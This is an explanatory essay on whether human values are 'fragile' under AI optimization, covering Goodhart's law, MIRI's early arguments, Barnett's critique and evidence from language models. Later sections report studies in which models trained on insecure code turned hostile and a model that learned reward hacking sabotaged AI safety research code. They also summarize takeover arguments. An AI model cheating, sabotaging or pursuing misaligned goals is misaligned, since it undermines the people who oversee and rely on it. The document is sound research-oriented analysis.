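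Grace also questioned the assumption that an AI would suddenly take over and keep its initial values forever. If AI gained influence gradually, people could keep correcting it, and the result would depend on whether they corrected it faster than its influence grew. She compared this with the present, where corporations and political processes pursue goals that don't match broad human values, while laws and social pressure restrain them. Even if some errors became permanent, people might still recognize the result as a wonderful utopia, though not the best possible one. She presented these as open empirical questions and did not estimate the speeds involved.

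John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, replied that nobody knows how to measure the distance between two sets of values. Two goals may seem close to a person but be far apart in the way a machine represents the world. In the boredom example, the agent's description of human values lacks only one line about repetition, so it is nearly perfect if you measure by length. But the omission is enormous if you measure by how wrong the agent's scores can get.

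Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, argued that the question "is value fragile?" is incomplete. He treats fragility as how much the outcome changes when someone's goals change a little, given a starting point and a process that shapes the future. A small error may be disastrous in an agent that always picks the highest-scoring action but harmless in one that picks at random from the best 1%. Turner also added a step to the argument that a future nobody optimized for human values would be worthless. He argued that making the universe even decent takes resources, and most other goals are best achieved by using those resources for something else.

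Turner mentioned a mathematical result that makes the meaning of "slightly" precise. Suppose that an agent's reward is never off by more than ε, in any situation. Then the agent loses at most 2ε per step compared with an agent that has the correct reward. To see why, write V(p) for the true average reward per step of a plan p, and V′(p) for its average by the agent's mistaken count. Let p* be the truly best plan and p′ the plan that looks best to the agent. Then

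V(p′) ≥ V′(p′) − ε ≥ V′(p*) − ε ≥ V(p*) − 2ε.

The middle step holds because the agent rates p′ at least as high as p*, and each of the others allows for an error of up to ε. If the best plan earns 5 per step and ε is 0.1, the agent earns at least 4.8, no matter how hard it optimizes. Slightly wrong values are therefore not fragile under this definition.

An agent that ignores repetition is more than slightly wrong in this sense. The eleventh time it has the same experience, the experience is worth about 0.01, but the agent counts it as 10. Since ε is close to 10, the result only guarantees that the agent loses no more than about 20 per step, which is useless when the best plan yields 5. The error might still be hard to notice in ordinary life. If one experience in a thousand is a first repeat, worth 5 instead of 10, the average error is only 0.005, so the agent looks almost perfect until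 it can choose a future made up entirely of repeats.

Wentworth later sketched a way to describe which errors matter. Near the best possible world, the loss from moving a distance d₁ in one respect, d₂ in another and so on is roughly

½ (λ₁d₁² + λ₂d₂² + …),

where a large λ marks something people care about a lot. If λ is 100 for one feature and 0.01 for another, a move of one unit costs 50 in the first and 0.005 in the second. A mistaken goal is harmless if it can push the world only in directions with a small λ. Wentworth said the sketch had many problems. In particular, the formula works only close to the best world, and a powerful agent with the wrong goal may end up far from it.

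### What happens when the agent searches harder

The worry about distant outcomes is a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Carlsmith considers this the closest thing he has seen to a formal argument for fragility. A slightly wrong goal and the right one may agree quite well on familiar outcomes, but a more powerful agent searches a much larger space of outcomes, where the two may no longer be related. If they aren't, the agent's favorite outcome is no better than one chosen at random, and a random arrangement of matter is worth very little. Carlsmith doesn't think the argument is conclusive, because someone still has to explain when and why the two goals diverge.

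Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell gave one answer in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021). In their model, human utility depends on several attributes of the world, but the agent's goal covers only some of them. If the agent always prefers more of the attributes in its goal, and its optimization settles on a final state, then every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible level. This happens because the agent keeps taking resources from the omitted attributes as long as it can use those resources to get more of what it wants. The harm depends on how low that level is. If novelty could fall to zero, the model would produce Yudkowsky's endless replay, but if something guaranteed a decent minimum, the loss could be modest.

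A goal can also be wrong without leaving anything out. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) mentions a suggestion by another researcher, Neth, to also study goals that respond to every attribute but are simpler than human values. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result doesn't cover such goals, so it doesn't show whether they would be disastrous.

But harder optimization doesn't always make things worse. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) reviews results in which the effect depends on how often extreme errors occur compared with extremely good outcomes. For example, an employer might hire whoever scores highest on a test. If brilliant people are more common than wildly inflated scores, the top scorer is probably brilliant, and testing more people helps. If inflated scores are more common, testing more people mostly turns up larger errors, and in the worst cases the top scorer's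 expected quality falls without limit. Yudkowsky's thesis depends on something like the second case holding for human values, and he didn't show that it does.

In a later essay, Carlsmith considers how extreme the optimization has to be. He thinks paperclips are a misleading example of a slight difference in values, because they are so unlike anything people want that even a halfhearted paperclip maximizer would produce very little of value. An AI with a slightly odd idea of honesty or helpfulness might behave well in most situations and go badly wrong only if it searched very hard. Some goals also don't require a hard search. An agent that wants at least one paperclip can make one and leave the rest of the universe alone. An agent that cares somewhat about what others want may also leave them well off, provided that it understands their wishes and its other aims don't outweigh them.

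### Other people and other powerful agents

The Goodhart argument can also apply to people. Carlsmith points out that classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, and negative utilitarians, who want as little suffering as possible, agree about most everyday choices. With unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians might prefer an empty one. Even two people who want to maximize pleasure might find each other's ideal universe worthless if they disagreed slightly about what perfect pleasure is. A reader similarly worried in 2009 that a future built on other people's morals might horrify him. Yudkowsky replied that the horror probably wouldn't last long, and that one human brain isn't competent to judge the whole future.

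People might agree if they reflected for long enough, but Carlsmith calls this a convenient assumption that nobody has properly defended. He also treats it as separate from fragility, since many different people could end up with the same values after reflection even if any remaining difference would be disastrous under extreme optimization. He guesses that many humans with unlimited power would create a far better universe than a paperclip maximizer would. If so, either human values are unusually similar or the argument for fragility is weaker than it looks. If the argument is weaker, AIs with roughly human values might also do reasonably well.

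Human societies also don't depend on everybody having the same values. They limit what any one person can do, so people rarely find out what their neighbors would do with absolute power. Carlsmith therefore thinks much of the danger comes from giving any agent that much power, whatever its values. Dividing the power among many agents may not help by itself. If some want staples and others want thumbtacks, they still fill the universe with things people don't value. People would also need enough power to protect what they care about, or at least some agents willing to protect it for them.

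One reader thought this was too gloomy. Population growth adds people with different values and reduces each person's share of power, yet most people are better off in a world of 8 billion than they would be in one of 800 million. Any one person is far weaker than everyone else combined, but laws and moral norms usually let that person keep a home and some freedom. The same arrangement could protect humans among powerful AIs. But people usually have something to trade with one another, and Yudkowsky expects misaligned AIs to be so far ahead of humans that we would have almost nothing to offer them.

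## How has the argument shaped AI alignment, and what do language models show about it?

AI alignment is the attempt to build AI systems whose goals are safe for them to pursue. Yudkowsky's argument entered the field mostly as a warning against giving a powerful AI a short goal written by hand. Saying what to do instead was harder, and the answers he and his colleagues gave over the next several years are central to a dispute about what language models have shown.

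### From a warning to a research program

Yudkowsky presented the argument to AI researchers in *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (2011), a short conference paper. "Friendly AI" was his term for a self-improving AI that turns out well for humanity. He observed that people new to the problem of building one tend to propose a simple design or object to constraining an AI at all. He thought the problem had a more complex solution, in which the AI would learn human values in detail, inherit them, and use them as a basis for further reflection.

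In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (2012), Muehlhauser and Helm examined simple designs by imagining a genie that will return in fifty years and enforce whatever moral theory you give it, exactly and everywhere. Both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded. If you tell the genie to maximize pleasure, it fills the universe with tiny minds that replay one pleasant experience. If you tell it to minimize human suffering, it painlessly kills everyone. If you ask it to satisfy human desires, it may rewire people to want only to lie on the ground, because that is easier to satisfy than their current desires.

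Muehlhauser and Helm also rejected letting a machine learn ethics from examples. They retold a story about an army that trained a neural network to spot tanks in photographs of a forest. The network passed its first tests but failed on new pictures. The photographs with tanks had been taken in different weather from those without, and the network had learned to recognize the weather. Yudkowsky had told the same story in 2008, with the weather reversed, and said he had never found an original source. Muehlhauser and Helm concluded that a goal system must be explicit to be safe.

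But Muehlhauser and Helm also thought that people can't state their own values. In one experiment, researchers showed men two photographs of women's faces, asked which was more attractive, and sometimes secretly handed back the other one. Very few of the men noticed, and the rest explained a choice they hadn't made. So Muehlhauser and Helm wanted programmers to specify a procedure instead. The machine would work out what people would want if they knew more and had more of the desires they wish they had, which Yudkowsky calls humanity's coherent extrapolated volition. They left open how well human values would survive an imperfect extrapolation, so the question of fragility applies to the procedure too.

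*Maverick Nannies and Danger Theses* (2015) criticized their paper for conflating two claims: that an AI can be dangerous without having any hostile goal, and that people may fail to give an AI good goals even if they try hard. The genie illustrates the danger of indifference well, but it is weaker evidence that careful efforts would fail, since careful people would not give a genie only one sentence of moral theory.

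MIRI's *Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications* (2013) lists the complexity and fragility of value as separate theses. Complexity here means Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a full description of something. The wiki article *Complexity of value* gives the example of philosopher William Frankena's list of things worth wanting for their own sake, which supposedly won't fit into one page of Python code. MIRI illustrated fragility with a phone number, which is useless if one digit is wrong.

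MIRI proposed the same remedy for both problems. Under "indirect normativity", a term from Nick Bostrom, the AI works out the right thing to do by studying how humans make decisions and idealizing the process. MIRI hoped that two projects that both did this correctly would get about equally good results, even if one had researchers who were 20% kinder. On this view, a list of values is fragile, but a method for finding values can tolerate some faults in the people who build it, as long as the method itself is right.

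Another way to cope with mistakes is to keep the ability to fix them. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein's research agenda for MIRI, has one section on specifying values and another on error-tolerant designs, meaning agents that accept correction from people.

### Barnett's challenge

Language models learn to predict text, and companies then train them to answer questions and follow instructions. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett argued that OpenAI's GPT-4 should make MIRI more optimistic about alignment.

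Barnett's argument depends on a distinction between understanding values and specifying them. An AI that merely understands human values might lie about them or say nothing. Specifying values requires a function you can consult that takes any outcome and judges it about as well as an ordinary person would. Barnett thought GPT-4 was well on the way to providing one. If you describe a rescue in which an explosion throws your mother clear of a fire but kills her, GPT-4 will judge the outcome bad. Developers could in principle use such answers as the goal of another machine. Barnett agreed that they would still have to make the machine care about that goal.

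According to Barnett's summary, Yudkowsky, MIRI's Nate Soares and their colleague Rob Bensinger replied that they had never doubted an AI would understand human values, and that the hard part was always making it care about them. Yudkowsky said much the same in his 2024 note on the burning-building post. In a comment there, he agreed that current models have part of the necessary knowledge, but he thought it was a mistake to conclude that alignment is easy.

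MIRI's slogan for this position was "the genie knows but doesn't care." Barnett reread Bensinger's essay of that name and found that its genie cares intensely about the goal its programmers wrote and ignores only what they meant by it. The programmers in that story fail to specify the goal correctly, and Barnett thinks language models represent progress on that problem.

### What the older texts support

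In his 2008 post *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky discussed a proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard. Hibbard wanted to train simple machines to recognize happiness in faces, voices and body language, and then make what they had learned the basic motive of more intelligent machines. Yudkowsky predicted that the result would be a galaxy full of tiny molecular smiley faces. Hibbard replied that a superintelligence would not make a mistake that any human could spot.

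Yudkowsky answered that examples never determine a category by themselves. If a picture consists of four squares, each black or white, there are 16 possible pictures and 2^16 = 65,536 ways to sort them into smiles and non-smiles. If you label ten of the pictures, 2^6 = 64 ways of sorting all 16 still agree with your labels. For pictures of 256 by 256 squares, there are 2^(2^65,536) ways, and no practical number of labels narrows that down to one. The machine has to generalize, and it may not do so as you would when given something that wasn't in its training data, such as a molecular smiley face.

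He went on to say that "the real problem of Friendly AI is one of communication", and that novices mistake it for a problem of coercing an AI. He meant communicating the boundaries of categories such as "good", which he thought no training data from the AI's childhood could fully convey. This passage is hard to reconcile with the claim that only making an AI care about human values was ever supposed to be difficult.

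Other passages support MIRI's reply. In the same post, Yudkowsky supposed that Hibbard had taught the AI exactly what a human smile is, and predicted that the AI, once powerful enough, would wire people's faces into permanent smiles. In an exchange with Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, he also expected an unfriendly AI to model human moral reasoning very accurately in order to manipulate people. It would have no reason to work out what they would want if they knew all the facts.

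MIRI makes both points within a few lines in a 2017 version of its agenda, which Barnett quotes. It says that writing out people's full intentions is implausible even for simple tasks, and that even if a machine is clever enough to work out those intentions, its designers must still build it to pursue them. It then suggests that machines could learn values from data, much as they learn to recognize cats.

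MIRI held that knowledge would not produce the right motives, and it also treated specification as a hard problem in its own right. Barnett is right that specification now looks easier than MIRI made it sound. Part of the reason is the order in which abilities arrived. Bensinger acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AIs to become so good with language before they matched humans in general scientific ability. If a machine understands "good" only once it is too powerful to correct, that understanding comes too late to help anyone set its goals.

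Language models do little to weaken the thesis that human values are complex. One reader estimated that GPT-4 is about 1,000 times larger than the human genome, so finding human values inside it doesn't show that they are simple. People also disagree about how good a specification of those values has to be. Barnett asks for one that matches an ordinary person's judgment, which fits the burning-building post's reference to the judgments "you would make". Some of his critics want one that captures what people would value after long reflection, which even a very thoughtful person can't report.

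### The most facelike image

Katja Grace, who has doubted since 2019 that value is fragile, later compared values with faces. Image generators trained on photographs produce faces with noses, though people might once have feared that such programs would miss an essential feature. If programs can learn something as intricate as a face without dropping a part, perhaps they can learn human values too.

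Soares replied that you don't get a face if you ask for the most facelike thing possible. Whether he was right depends on whether the program generates faces or recognizes them. A generator produces typical images. One commenter set a face generator's random inputs to zero, their most probable value, and got a normal-looking person. A recognizer gives any image a score, and a search for the highest score tends to find a strange pattern that nobody would take for a face, even if the recognizer is excellent at sorting ordinary photographs.

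An AI that writes the sort of plan a decent person would write is like the generator. An AI that searches all possible futures for the one its model of human values scores highest is like the search through images. Yudkowsky's argument is about the second kind. A strong search also separates things that normally go together. For example, someone who lies badly usually has to be honest to avoid getting caught. Examples from bad liars therefore won't teach a machine whether people care about honesty or about not getting caught, and the difference matters a great deal once the machine can lie well.

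Designers can combine the two approaches by looking for high scores only among plausible images or plans. Defenders of Grace's analogy thought future AIs might plan this way. A critic answered that such a machine can't do anything very different from what people have done before, and that most good futures would look strange to us. Yudkowsky agrees that they would, and expects a real eutopia to frighten visitors from the present. But people who would settle for a familiar and merely decent future might gladly accept the restriction.

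### From knowing to acting

OpenAI's 2022 work on InstructGPT shows that a model's knowledge and behavior can differ. OpenAI took a version of GPT-3 with 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training, and trained it further on human demonstrations and ratings. People preferred its answers to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The larger model had presumably learned more about what people want, but it hadn't been trained to act on that knowledge. Yudkowsky's distinction is therefore real, though modest extra training closed much of the gap.

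Later that year, Anthropic had a model generate much of its own training material, guided by a short list of principles in plain English. By 2026, optimists could argue from such methods that alignment had become tractable. Researchers can now study how well human values last in a machine and how far they generalize, which was impossible before 2022 because nobody could put those values into a machine. In one example, a child asks where to find the farm that the family dog went to, and the model tells the child to ask their parents. To answer this way, the model has to know why parents tell that story and act on that knowledge.

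The same optimists concede that people can still trick models into dropping their values, and that models sometimes fail even when no one is trying to trick them. Most conversations are also short, so they rarely test whether a model's values stay stable over time. Good behavior in a chat is evidence that a model knows human values and usually acts on them, but it tells us little about what the model would choose if it searched through possible futures.

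*Emergent Misalignment* (2025) measured what happens to a model's other values when training changes one kind of behavior. Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security holes that the user had not asked for and was not told about, then asked it questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of these questions, the trained model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, while the original model gave none. The effect disappeared when users in the training examples asked for the insecure code for a class.

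In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues let a model learn to cheat on programming tasks. The model began to misbehave elsewhere too, and when they had it work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. When they told it during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated, but the misbehavior mostly did not spread beyond those tasks.

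These results show that a small fault in training can damage far more than the behavior it touches. But the models didn't change like Yudkowsky's imaginary minds, which each lose one value and keep all the others. They seemed to move toward a different kind of character, so a developer might notice the damage in ordinary conversation. The effects of good training may also spread beyond the behavior being trained. Both experiments examined how models act, but neither tested what would happen if a model pursued its values with enormous power.

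Yudkowsky and Soares remain pessimistic. *Computers Don't Want* (2025), a review of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), summarizes their argument that advanced AI will act as though it had desires, that those desires will be incompatible with human needs, and that it will be able to eliminate us. Their argument requires only that people can predict a machine's behavior by reasoning as if it wanted things, whether or not it literally does. They also compare training to human evolution to argue that it doesn't reliably produce the motives the trainers intended.

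The alignment researcher Paul Christiano had suggested animal breeding as a better comparison. Unlike natural selection, which has no aim, a breeder can check each generation for the traits she wants. He thought that if careful people bred humans for friendliness and willingness to accept correction, they would quite likely succeed across the present range of human behavior. He expected the process to break down only far beyond current human abilities. Present language models fit his comparison fairly well, but we can't tell from them where the process would break down.

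### A narrow target for the best future

A newer version of the fragility argument comes from longtermists, who think that improving the distant future is among the most important things people can do. In *No Easy Eutopia* (August 2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill treat the value of a future as several factors multiplied together, so a single flaw could remove most of the value a civilization might have achieved. For example, it might be free and rich but mistreat its digital minds.

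Suppose there are ten factors and a future scores 80% on each. If the scores were averaged, it would have 80% of the best possible value. Multiplied together, they give

0.8^10 ≈ 0.11,

or 11%. To reach even half of the best possible value, the future would need about 93% on every factor. A zero anywhere makes the whole product zero, as with one wrong digit in MIRI's phone number, but a factor at 50% only halves it.

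Saying that a future misses most of the achievable value is a much weaker claim than saying it is worthless. If the best future contains a trillion wonderful lives, 11% of its value is equivalent to 110 billion of them. The weaker claim also depends on multiplying the values of a future's parts together. If they add up instead and all ten parts matter equally, losing one removes a tenth of the value.

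A narrow range of good futures is also easier to reach if people aim for it. In the companion essay, *Convergence and Compromise*, MacAskill and Moorhouse consider whether people might come to agree on what is best, or trade with one another if they don't. For example, one of two equally powerful groups might want to keep Earth as it is, while the other wants to fill distant galaxies with happy people. Splitting everything equally would give each group half of what it wants, but if the first takes Earth and the second takes the galaxies, both get nearly all of it. This trade fails if the groups want the same galaxies for incompatible purposes, or if one of them can get more by making threats. It also requires that people with good values still have enough power to be worth bargaining with.
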